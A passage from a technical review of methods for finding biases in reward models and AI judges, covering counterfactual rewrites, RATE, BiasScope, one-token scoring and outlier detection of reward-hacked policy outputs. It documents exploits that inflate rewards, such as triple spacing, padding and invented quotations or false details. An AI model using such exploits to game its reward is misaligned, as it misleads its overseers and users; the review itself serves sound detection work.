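| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 | 0.02 |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | +0.24 | +1.05 | +0.39 | 0.22 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.80 | +3.20 | +2.46 | 0.21 |
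| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| Unethical behaviour | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | +2.07 | +1.77 | +0.58 | 0.20 |
| Unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that get people caught | +1.87 | +1.57 | +0.12 | 0.34 |

The evidence for the biases in the last three rows is weaker, because their effect on the reward was not clearly different from zero when Grok was the rewriter. The other seven biases had a clear effect with every rewriter.

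One of the seven candidates that failed was ending a programming answer with "Hope this helps!" It raised the reward by about 0.9 with all three rewriters, but the judge was split exactly evenly, so by the definition used here it is a harmless preference, not a bias.

The evidence that the ten confirmed features are unwanted comes mostly from Claude's preferences and the researchers' own reading. That hardly matters for triple spacing, which the judge rejected in 98% of pairs. It matters more for the largest effect in the table, the suggestion to see a mental health professional. Someone who asks whether the moon landing was staged may find the suggestion condescending, but other readers may think it kind, and there are no human votes to settle the question.

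### From a typo to triple spacing

Wang and colleagues found the preference for triple spacing the most surprising of their results, and they traced how the search reached it.

| Generation | Feature | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spacing | +0.41 | 0.03 |

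One of the sampled answers contained a typo, and the proposing model listed typos as a feature. Typos lowered the reward, and doubled words lowered it more. The search still kept these features because its filter allows some negative values of R(A) and because the judge penalized them so heavily that they were near the frontier. A search that kept only features with a positive R(A) would have dropped them. The next mutation changed spacing instead of words, and R(A) became positive. Triple spacing had a lower R(A) than extra spacing in general, but the search kept it because its J(A) was also much lower. On the unseen test prompts, the R(A) of triple spacing was above 1 with two of the rewriters and exactly 1 with Grok.

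The preference also depends heavily on the topic. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spacing on all 20 topics, the reward clearly rose on 11, by as much as 2.37 points for conspiracy theories, and clearly fell on seven, including by 2.20 points for Python debugging and 3.68 for workplace emails. The average change over the 20 topics is only about +0.07 points, so a search over an even mixture of these prompts would have found almost no effect. This is a strong argument for searching one topic at a time.

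The search can also find a real bias but describe it too narrowly, as it did with the unsourced quotations from officials. In one pair, a user asks whether a video game has quietly gained a feature. In the original answer, the model says that it cannot verify this. The rewritten answer puts the same words in quotation marks and attributes them to the game's studio. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference for specific invented details that are false but not obviously so, and they wrote this new feature by hand before seeing the test results. They told the rewriter to preserve the length, the tone and any refusal.

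The invented details raised the reward by 2.52 ± 0.51 points on average, about twice the effect of the quotations. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 means that the reward model predicts people will prefer the invented version 93% of the time, but the judge preferred it 15.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues advise reading the pairs at the end of a search because it took a person to see the general pattern here.

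### Does searching in depth help?

The path to triple spacing suggests that repeated mutation can reach features that nobody would propose from the samples alone. To test this more broadly, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tried 320 candidates. The first was the five-round search already described, the second ran for three rounds with eight variations per survivor, and the third tested all 320 candidates in a single round.

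Each search's score was the sum of R(A) over the biases that passed validation, with a bias counting for less if its description closely resembled that of a stronger one. The deepest search scored highest, followed by the three-round search and then the flat one.

Wang and colleagues ran each search only once, to save money, and only six topics yielded any validated biases in this comparison. The order of the three searches could easily change with different random samples, and they say that firm conclusions would need more runs. The deep search's lead may also come partly from repeated measurement rather than mutation. It measures its survivors again on a new sample of prompts in every round, so lucky candidates have more chances to drop out, while the flat search picks its ten finalists from one batch of 32 prompts.

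Mutation addresses a known weakness of the first step. When Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model, the proposing model did best if a fair share of the sampled answers had the feature and a fair share lacked it. Features absent from all the samples have to come from another source, such as mutation.

### What else changes in a rewrite

The main objection to all this is that R(A) measures the effect of everything the rewriter changed, and a rewriter usually changes more than one thing.

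Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* that using a language model to rewrite text can give misleading results when testing for a bias. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score, and the first letter should not affect it. They then told GPT-4o to change whether a review began with a vowel and leave everything else alone, but it also corrected the typos. One badly misspelt review scored −7.6, and the version rewritten to begin with a consonant scored −5.6. Judging by that pair alone, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by two points.

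RATE deals with this by rewriting twice, as Bharadwaj and colleagues later did too. GPT-4o takes the rewritten review and changes it back, so that it begins with a vowel again. The typos are still gone, and the score is still −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero, which is correct. For a response y that has the feature, the estimate is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

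where Re(y, 0) means rewriting y to remove the feature and Re(y, 1) means rewriting it to add the feature. (The prompt is left out for brevity.) For a response that lacks the feature, the two rewrites happen in the opposite order. As the researchers added more typos, RATE's estimate stayed near zero. The estimate from a single rewrite moved steadily away from it, and so did a plain comparison of reviews that do and don't start with a vowel.

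Reber and colleagues applied the correction to several reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench and found that length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested. One model had been designed partly to reduce length bias, and its improvement over an earlier model was smaller than it first appeared. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough for routine use.

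Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. First, the side effects of rewriting must be equally likely whether the rewriter is adding the feature or removing it. Second, the reward must be the sum of one part that depends on the feature and another that depends on the side effects. Typo correction fits the first assumption well, because GPT-4o corrects typos both when adding the feature and when removing it.

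Most sampled responses lacked the features in question, so Wang and colleagues saved money by using the original response as the version without the feature instead of rewriting twice. Each pair therefore compares an original with a single rewrite, the design that failed in the film-review test. As other safeguards, they told the rewriters to make minimal edits and leave mistakes alone, looked for agreement between the three rewriters, and had a language model grade the edits. It gave the great majority 9 or 10 out of 10.

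The rewriters agreed only moderately. For individual pairs, the reward differences from any two rewriters had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.53, so one rewriter's results account for only about a quarter of the variation in another's. Over all 17 candidates, the mean R(A) was 2.03 with GPT-5-mini, 1.31 with Claude Haiku and 0.80 with Grok, and GPT-5-mini gave the largest of the three values for 12 of the 17. The search used only GPT-5-mini, so it would tend to select features that score well when GPT-5-mini does the editing. The clearest example is a preference for long, dense bullet points in answers about TikTok videos, where the reward difference was 6.37 with GPT-5-mini but 0.27 and 0.99 with the others. This candidate failed the final test.

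Comparing three rewriters cannot catch a mistake that all three make, such as tidying grammar. RATE removes that kind of error by rewriting each response twice, but it cannot separate a feature from changes that always come with it. Many of the sampled responses in Wang and colleagues' examples are bare refusals such as "I can't help with that." Adding the mental health suggestion roughly triples the length of such a response and makes it sound more helpful, and removing the suggestion would reverse both changes. RATE would therefore still give a large effect, without showing whether the reward rises because of this particular suggestion or would rise with almost any extra sentence. A comparison with a neutral sentence of the same length would help to answer that.

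Of the confirmed biases, triple spacing is the least open to this objection. In the published examples, both versions contain the same words, and find-and-replace could produce the pairs without a language model.

RATE can only measure a feature that someone has already named. Contrastive explanations, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, have the same limitation. The method changes a response along each of 15 attributes written in advance and measures how this affects the reward model's preference between two responses.

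### Training a model to explain the scores

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to propose the features itself, and use edits in both directions to teach it which proposals are right. This explainer reads a prompt with two responses, one of which the reward model scored higher, and writes short descriptions of behaviour that might account for the difference. They call these descriptions mechanisms, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

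A language model then tests each mechanism with two edits. It first marks the short phrases in each response that show the behaviour, so that the edits stay local. It then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower the reward.

Testing in both directions guards against some of the errors that RATE corrects. For example, if a rewriter's tidying always adds half a point to the reward, adding an irrelevant behaviour will appear to raise the reward, but so will removing it, and the mechanism will fail the test.

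The explainer first learns to imitate mechanisms that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of responses. It then proposes several sets of mechanisms for each of 4,000 other pairs. Those that pass both tests become preferred examples, and the rest become rejected ones. The explainer learns to favour the preferred ones through direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

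He and colleagues evaluated the result on 300 new pairs, with three mechanisms for each. The table shows how often the mechanisms passed with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, and an explainer with 4 billion parameters.

| Source of the mechanisms | Adding raised the reward | Removing lowered it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
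| Explainer after imitation only | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer after both stages | 65% | 59% | 48% |

After imitation alone, the explainer was slightly worse than GPT-4o, its teacher. The second stage, which used feedback from the reward model, made it clearly better than GPT-4o. It also beat GPT-4o on two other reward models, by smaller margins of about 5 to 7 points. Three training runs with different random seeds gave nearly identical results on one of these two models.

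Even so, just over half of the best explainer's mechanisms failed, and the 48% that succeeded met a low standard. Any change in the predicted direction counted as a success, however small, and each mechanism was tested on a single pair. If the edits moved the reward up or down at random, a mechanism would pass both tests about a quarter of the time. A pass is therefore weak evidence for any one mechanism, much weaker than passing the significance tests that Wang and colleagues required.

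Edits in both directions also do not solve the problem of other changes that come with the feature. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the question was "Why can cattle fly?" and the lower-scoring response was muddled and implied that cattle have wings. To make it answer directly, the rewriter inserted a statement that cattle cannot fly, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit made the response more direct, but it also added the correct answer, which may be what raised the reward.

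### Six biases from 50 pairs

Most mechanisms that pass describe good qualities. When He and colleagues collected recurring ones for RM-Mistral-7B, another open reward model, the list of 15 included direct answers and concrete examples. To find biases, they took 50 pairs of responses and kept a mechanism only if it passed both tests and the reward model had preferred the response that people rejected. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered what remained. For RM-Mistral-7B this left six:

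- padding that adds little
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's details back to them
- going beyond what the user asked
- wording that is more decisive than the content justifies
- precise ranges of uncertainty that make an answer seem better calibrated

The human preferences are an advantage because they don't depend on a language model's judgments. But people compared the original responses, not the edited ones. Their votes show that the reward model scored the wrong response higher overall, which could happen even if the feature were harmless or welcome.

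The search by He and colleagues was also less open-ended than their description of it as working without predefined bias categories. GPT-4o wrote the training examples from a prompt that lists possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, "prestige language", confidence and validation. About a fifth of the training pairs came from datasets built around known kinds of reward hacking. An explainer that learned from these examples would probably report padding, polished language and overconfidence. Wang and colleagues took more care to avoid this problem by not telling their proposing model that a reward model was involved.

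He and colleagues then tested whether the biases could help repair reward models. They searched each of three reward models for biases and had GPT-4o add those biases to rejected responses in ordinary preference data. They kept the cases where the preferred response was still better and fine-tuned each reward model on them, mixed with an equal amount of general data. A control model was fine-tuned on the same total amount of data, all of it general. The table gives scores on RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench, which test resistance to biases and hacking, and on JudgeBench, which measures general accuracy.

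| Reward model | Extra training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | General data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | With targeted data | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | General data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | With targeted data | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
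| | General data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | With targeted data | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

General data alone, the control, produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench, so without this control the targeted data would have looked far more effective than they were. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data produced most of the improvement for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, adding 5.3 and 4.4 points beyond the control. For the stronger Skywork model, the targeted data added less than half a point on either test, too little to show that the biases mattered.

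### Searching for biases in the judge

Wang and colleagues define a bias by what a language-model judge rates as worse, so the judge's own biases limit what they can find. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for unknown biases in such judges. The same search could in principle run on a reward model, but it relies on judges explaining their choices, and a model that only returns a number cannot explain them.

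BiasScope starts from a list of seven known biases, such as favouring longer answers or deferring to authorities, and a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. A large "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse response in each pair to carry a bias drawn at random from the list. The judge then chooses a response and explains why. When it chooses the worse one, BiasScope prompts it to justify that choice at greater length, which tends to expose more of its reasoning. The teacher identifies the biases these justifications seem to reveal and merges any that overlap.

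To validate a new bias, the teacher writes it into the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. If the judge then makes more errors than it did on the original pairs, the bias is added to the list, and the cycle repeats up to four times.

Lai and colleagues ran this method on seven open models and validated between 14 and 48 biases in each. The biased rewrites raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose the most, from 41.7% to 52.5%, which is slightly worse than guessing.

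The counts are much less reliable than the average increase, because any rise in errors is enough for a bias to pass. For Qwen3-8B, rewriting the answers to carry "moral licensing" raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. The error rate on the unaltered pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from one round to the next. A candidate with no effect would still pass nearly half the time. The search found the most biases, 48, in the weakest judge, whose error rate on the original pairs was already 48.6%, close to chance. The list of 14 for Qwen3-8B also includes length bias, one of the seven the search started with, and both "educational value bias" and "educational bias".

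The problem of confounded rewrites is more serious here than in the search by Wang and colleagues. Confirmation bias is a habit of the judge, so it is unclear what a rewriter could add to a response to represent it. Yet when the teacher rewrote the wrong answers to add confirmation bias, Qwen3-8B's error rate rose from 36.6% to 42.7%. A likely explanation is that almost any rewrite by a 72-billion-parameter model makes a wrong answer more convincing. Rewriting the answers without trying to add a bias would have tested this.

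Lai and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that the rewriting had accidentally corrected some wrong answers. The share of pairs in which both answers agreed rose from 6.6% to 8.5%, too little to account for most of the extra errors. The second was length. On the RewardBench dataset, the biased rewrites raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, and cutting the rewritten responses back to about their original length lowered it to 27.9%. For Mistral-7B the rates were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Lai and colleagues take the remaining increase as evidence that length was not the main cause. But cutting the responses removed more than 85% of the increase for both models, which fits length being the main cause at least as well. Cutting also deletes content, including any biased material at the end, so the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the biased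 content.

There is better evidence that stronger judges have the same weaknesses. Lai and colleagues took ten biases that they had found in the smallest judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and wrote them into the wrong answers in JudgeBench. They kept the pairs that fooled a 32-billion-parameter model whichever answer came first, and had people remove those in which the two answers agreed. The remaining 1,178 pairs make up a new benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original benchmark to 74.7% on the new one, Kimi K2's from 27.4% to 56.0%, and that of Doubao Seed 1.6, the most robust of the five models tested, from 11.9% to 20.4%. These results show that very different judges tend to err on the same wrong answers. They don't show how often a judge errs in normal use, because selecting pairs that had already fooled one model inflates the rates.

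The search for reward model biases discards any feature that the judge also likes, even if people dislike it. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable and well aligned. That is reasonable for triple spacing, which any competent reader would reject, but less so for a confident tone or an impressive-looking explanation, which can sway both judges and reward models. Questions with known answers, such as those in JudgeBench, avoid this problem for mathematics, code and factual knowledge. Tone and style have no answer key, so a search would need people to vote on the rewritten pairs.

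## Patterns in large sets of scored responses and preference data

Some researchers first look for patterns in the comparisons used to train reward models, or in a very large set of responses that a reward model has scored, and then interpret them. This can reveal features that neither a person nor a language model would have proposed. But a pattern in existing text is only a correlation, so researchers still need to test whether the feature itself changes the reward model's score.

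### Scoring every one-token answer

One-token responses are few enough that a computer can score them all. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top 20 on RewardBench. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, including word fragments, emojis and pieces of computer code. Each reward model started from either Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000 tokens, or Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000. For a Gemma-based model, there are already about 65 billion possible two-token answers.

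The table shows some of the results for two reward models from the same developer, who used the same preference data for both.

| | Gemma-based model (2B) | Llama-based model (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47), "sonder" (4.22), "HOPE" (4.16) | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE" (3.25), "LIFE" (3.20), "CONNECTION" (2.97) |
| Among the lowest scores | Words for rape and murder, "Hitler" and slurs (about −9.5), "blacks" (−9.25) | ".assertFalse" (−11.43), "homosexuals" (−11.31), "jihadists" (−11.06) |

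Hardly anyone would have thought to test "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. It also scored well as an answer to what "the worst thing ever" is.

The low scores for "blacks" and "homosexuals" are more worrying. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe, rejected responses in the training data, so the reward models learned to give the words themselves low scores. This is hard to confirm because developers document their training data poorly.

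The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with votes from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or ideas they rank higher. It had collected about 1.8 million votes from 12,515 users on some 7,500 items. The reward models' rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.29 with the human ranking. Ignoring ties, that means a reward model and the voters put about 65% of pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. Two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order. The voters ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Visitors to one website are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not, but neither fact easily explains a gap of more than 6,000 places.

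Christian and colleagues also report that reward models overvalue common words. Scores rose with a word's frequency in English in eight of the ten models for "greatest" and in all ten for "best". However, common words also tend to be more positive, which weakens this evidence. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst".

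### What one-token answers leave out

This search scores every possible one-token answer, so none can score higher than the one at the top of the list. It also doesn't need a language model to choose the candidates. That makes it a good way to compare what different reward models associate with good and bad.

But sycophancy, padding, invented quotations and even simple formatting cannot appear in a single token. Christian and colleagues therefore also searched for slightly longer answers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that swaps one token at a time and uses the model's gradients to choose the swaps. The Gemma-based model in the table gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56. One of the best longer answers was "LOVE" between double asterisks, the Markdown code for bold text, which nearly doubled the score to 9.05.

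It is also unclear what a low score for a single word implies about a full response. The reward model may give a lower score to a history essay because it mentions Black people, or it may only have learned that naming a group is a bad answer to a question about the best or worst thing in the world. A low score would be correct for the "worst" question, because the answer would be hateful. Scoring pairs of ordinary responses that differ only in the mention would distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers also acknowledge that they do not know how these preferences interact with the starting model and the drift penalty during policy training.

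### Preferences that come from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated why one reward model scored love highest and the other scored freedom highest. They scored answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. They then used word lists from psychology for "agency", meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and "communion", meaning relationships ("friends", "love").

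Among the same ten reward models, the Llama-based ones ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. On average, five of the ten best answers for a Gemma-based model were communion words and none were agency words. For a Llama-based model, an average of 3.7 were communion words and 2.3 were agency words.

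The same difference exists in the language models that the reward models started from. To show this, Christian and colleagues rearranged the formula for the ideal policy. Any two language models π₁ and π₂ define a reward that would turn the first into the second, which is β log(π₂/π₁) plus a constant. Used directly, this gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by how likely the token is:

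½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p and q are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. A word that goes from 10% to 60% scores 0.35 × 1.79 = 0.63. A junk token that goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio almost four times as large, but its weighted score is practically zero. When they compared a small Gemma model with a small Llama model in this way, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token. "Love" had the lowest, apart from the asterisks for bold text. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models that they tried, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

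They then trained their own reward models on both base models, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Training on about 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, but did not close the gap between either base model and a third, Qwen. Two published reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developer had used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

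Favouring freedom over love does not meet the earlier definition of a bias, because nobody has shown that people object to it. The result is more important for showing that two reward models can learn from the same comparisons and end up with different preferences, so a search of the comparisons alone would miss the difference.

### Outliers among a policy's responses

Researchers can also search the many responses that a policy writes during training. If the policy has learned an exploit, some of its responses should look unlike anything the starting model wrote. It is hard to define "unlike" in a way that ignores harmless variation.

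Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a solution in *InfoRM*. Their reward model compresses each prompt and response, X, into a short list of numbers, S, and computes the reward only from S. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − w · I(X; S | Y)

Y is the human choice, w is a weight, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term keeps information that helps predict what people chose, and the second removes the rest. Because these quantities are hard to compute, the training uses an approximation. The network outputs an average and a spread for each number in S and draws a random value from the distribution they describe. Training penalizes the network when that distribution differs from a standard normal distribution.

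The researchers compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning in this compressed form. Most of the responses that GPT-4 judged over-optimised lay far from the starting model's responses. In reward models without the compression step, over-optimisation and distance were only weakly linked.

Miao and colleagues track the effect during training with the Cluster Separation Index. They group the policy's responses into clusters, multiply the number of responses in each cluster by the distance from its centre to the nearest response of the starting model, and add up the results. If 80 of 100 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 and the other 20 form one at a distance of 6, the index is 40 + 120 = 160. If all 100 were at a distance of 0.5, it would be 50. In one run against a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. A developer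 could use such a jump as a signal to stop training.

The successor, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), replaces the clusters with a statistical test of each response. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where s is the compressed response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's responses. This distance counts a deviation as large only if it is large relative to the usual variation in that direction. With a single number instead of a list, D would be an ordinary z-score. If the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution, D² follows a known distribution (chi-squared), which gives a p-value. The method flags responses with a p-value below 0.01, so about 1% of the starting model's own responses would be flagged by chance. The share of a policy's responses that it flags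 is the measure of how severe the hacking is. Miao and colleagues report that hacked responses appeared as outliers across four language models and 15 datasets, and they also use the distance as a penalty during training.

As with Adv-RM's attacks, someone still has to read the flagged responses and work out what they share. The evidence that outliers are hacked responses also rests on already known behaviours. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 checked for excessive caution, departures from what the user wanted, and repetitive or meaningless text. If an outlier contained another kind of exploit, GPT-4 might have classified it as normal.

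Outlier detection is also likely to miss exploits made up of ordinary-looking responses. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, policies overused lists, but each list would have looked ordinary on its own because only the proportion of lists had changed. The compression step is unlikely to discard a property such as list formatting, because it helps predict what people chose.

A more direct method, which neither version of InfoRM uses, is to collect the highest-scoring responses and group them to see what they share. Simple grouping would probably sort them by subject, because a padded answer about cooking resembles other answers about cooking more than it resembles a padded answer about law. Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes most of this problem.

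### Explaining preference data with 32 features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison to look for the features that explain people's choices in a preference dataset. The method has three steps.

The first step turns each response into a text embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 units, called latents, of which about four are active for any one pair. This forces each latent to stand for a difference that recurs across many pairs. (Other researchers train sparse autoencoders on a reward model's own activations instead.)

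In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values for a latent and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". GPT-5-mini uses this description to judge which response in each of 300 new pairs shows the feature more. The researchers keep the description only if these judgments correlate significantly with the latent's values.

The third step estimates how each feature relates to the human choice, using a logistic regression:

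P(A preferred) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here zⱼ is the value of latent j, ℓ is the difference in word count between responses A and B, and α, βⱼ and γ are fitted constants. Including ℓ prevents a feature from appearing to matter merely because it accompanies longer responses. The regression considers one latent at a time, so the estimate for one feature can still include the effects of others that occur with it. For example, the estimate for a latent for headings and lists may include some of the effect of an answer being careful and well organised.

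Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven widely used datasets. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The table shows some of their findings. The third column shows how much each feature changes a response's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
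|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Predictions from the 32 latents had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The latents therefore account for about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over chance. The remaining third comes from signal that the latents' descriptions miss, which may include some unknown biases.

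Some evidence also suggests that the descriptions reflect people's reasons. In part of one dataset, annotators had explained their choices in writing. In 60.4% of cases, a language model judged that at least one of the four active features matched the explanation, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

### From a pattern in the data to a reward model

The best-supported link between a dataset pattern and a flaw in a reward model comes from refusals on LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots. Movva and colleagues read the response pairs with the largest values for the refusal latent. They found that one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and that people overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied.

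The researchers then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result. The swaps raised accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, while performance in other areas did not clearly change. The "+37%" safety gain in the paper's abstract refers to this increase of 37 percentage points in the reward model's accuracy, not to a gain in the safety of a chatbot. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model trained without the swaps had learned to favour the unsafe answers. The model trained with them did better than chance but was still wrong more than half the time.

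The preference against sustainability in Community Alignment is more surprising, and less clearly a flaw. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the responses brought up sustainability where it had little to do with the prompt. They warn that a reward model might learn the simpler rule that any mention of sustainability is bad, and apply it even when a user asks about the environment. Testing this would require a reward model trained on these data and a set of prompts where sustainability is relevant.

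The method can also show when people disagree about whether something is a flaw. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's win rate by 48 points, yet an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A reward model that scores lists higher therefore matches the preferences of most, but not all, of these annotators.

With only 32 latents per dataset, each one has to cover a difference that appears fairly often, so rare features mostly go undetected. Triple spacing, for example, is so rare in ordinary responses that it would not get a latent no matter how much it raised a reward model's score.

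### UNMASK and the RewardBench 2 data

An embedding captures the surface features of a text only roughly. *UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), looks for them precisely by having GPT-4o write each suspected pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A line might check whether a response has more than 300 words. GPT-4o receives examples without their labels. A second language model checks the code, and UNMASK runs the approved lines on the whole dataset.

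A statistical test then measures whether the pattern is associated with a particular label. A pattern must pass this test on one part of the data, after a correction for the number of patterns tested, and again on held-out data.

Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK for text classifiers, but they also ran these stages on the six parts of RewardBench 2. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, so 1 means no association.

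| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern in the response | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | The phrase "step by step" | Preferred | 3.8 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Preferred | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

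In the first row, 82% of the responses with more than 300 words were rejected, and the odds ratio of 6.4 implies that about 42% of shorter responses were. The sixth part, which tests precise instruction-following, produced no significant patterns out of 95 candidates. Some of the patterns in other parts are plainly accidents of which questions were asked, such as the one in the Ties part, where responses that named a Harry Potter house tended to be preferred.

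The paper presents these results as a rediscovery of known reward model biases, without any prompting to look for them. The results do involve the same subjects, namely length, formatting and refusals. But in the Focus and Ties parts the longer answers are the rejected ones, so a reward model with the usual length bias would do badly there. Ravuru and Srivastava had no target reward model in this experiment, so the results describe the benchmark and cannot show what any reward model prefers.

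Knowing these patterns is still useful to anyone who relies on the benchmark, because a reward model could raise its score by learning them. For example, one that simply favoured apologies would probably do well on the safety questions. The 1,000 swapped LMArena pairs taught the reward model to prefer refusals, so part of the gain from relabelling may reflect a general preference for refusals rather than a better ability to identify when a refusal is appropriate.

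### When the model has not learned the pattern

Ravuru and Srivastava did check whether ordinary text classifiers used the patterns. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK found ten patterns in the training data. They then had GPT-4o edit examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, and measured how far the classifiers' predictions moved.

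BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. The test did not show that either model relied on the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, but it used only 27 edited examples for that pattern and could easily have missed a moderate effect. In film reviews, the search found words such as "excellent" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Removing them moved BERT's predictions by less than one percentage point on average, and the test did not show that BERT relied on any of the 13 patterns tested. The strength of a correlation in the data is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on it.

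The same caution applies to preference data. A feature that people reject by a wide margin may have no effect on the reward model's scores, perhaps because the model has learned something else that predicts the choice better. A reward model can also inherit a preference from its base model that is absent from the comparisons, as the love and freedom results show.

A small change to the method of Movva and colleagues would address part of this. Their regression predicts which response people chose, but it could also be used to predict which response the reward model scored higher. A feature with a much larger effect on the reward model's choices than on people's would be a good candidate for a bias, whether it came from the data or from the base model. This would still be a correlation, so the next step would be building counterfactual pairs and measuring R(A) and J(A).

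## Looking inside the reward model

Most of the methods so far use only the text given to the reward model and the score it returns. Anyone with the model's weights can also examine the calculations in between. If some of the intermediate quantities correspond to recognisable features, such as an apology or a web address, a researcher could list the ones that raise the score most and look for any that shouldn't, without first having to guess what the bias might be.

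### Splitting an activation into latents

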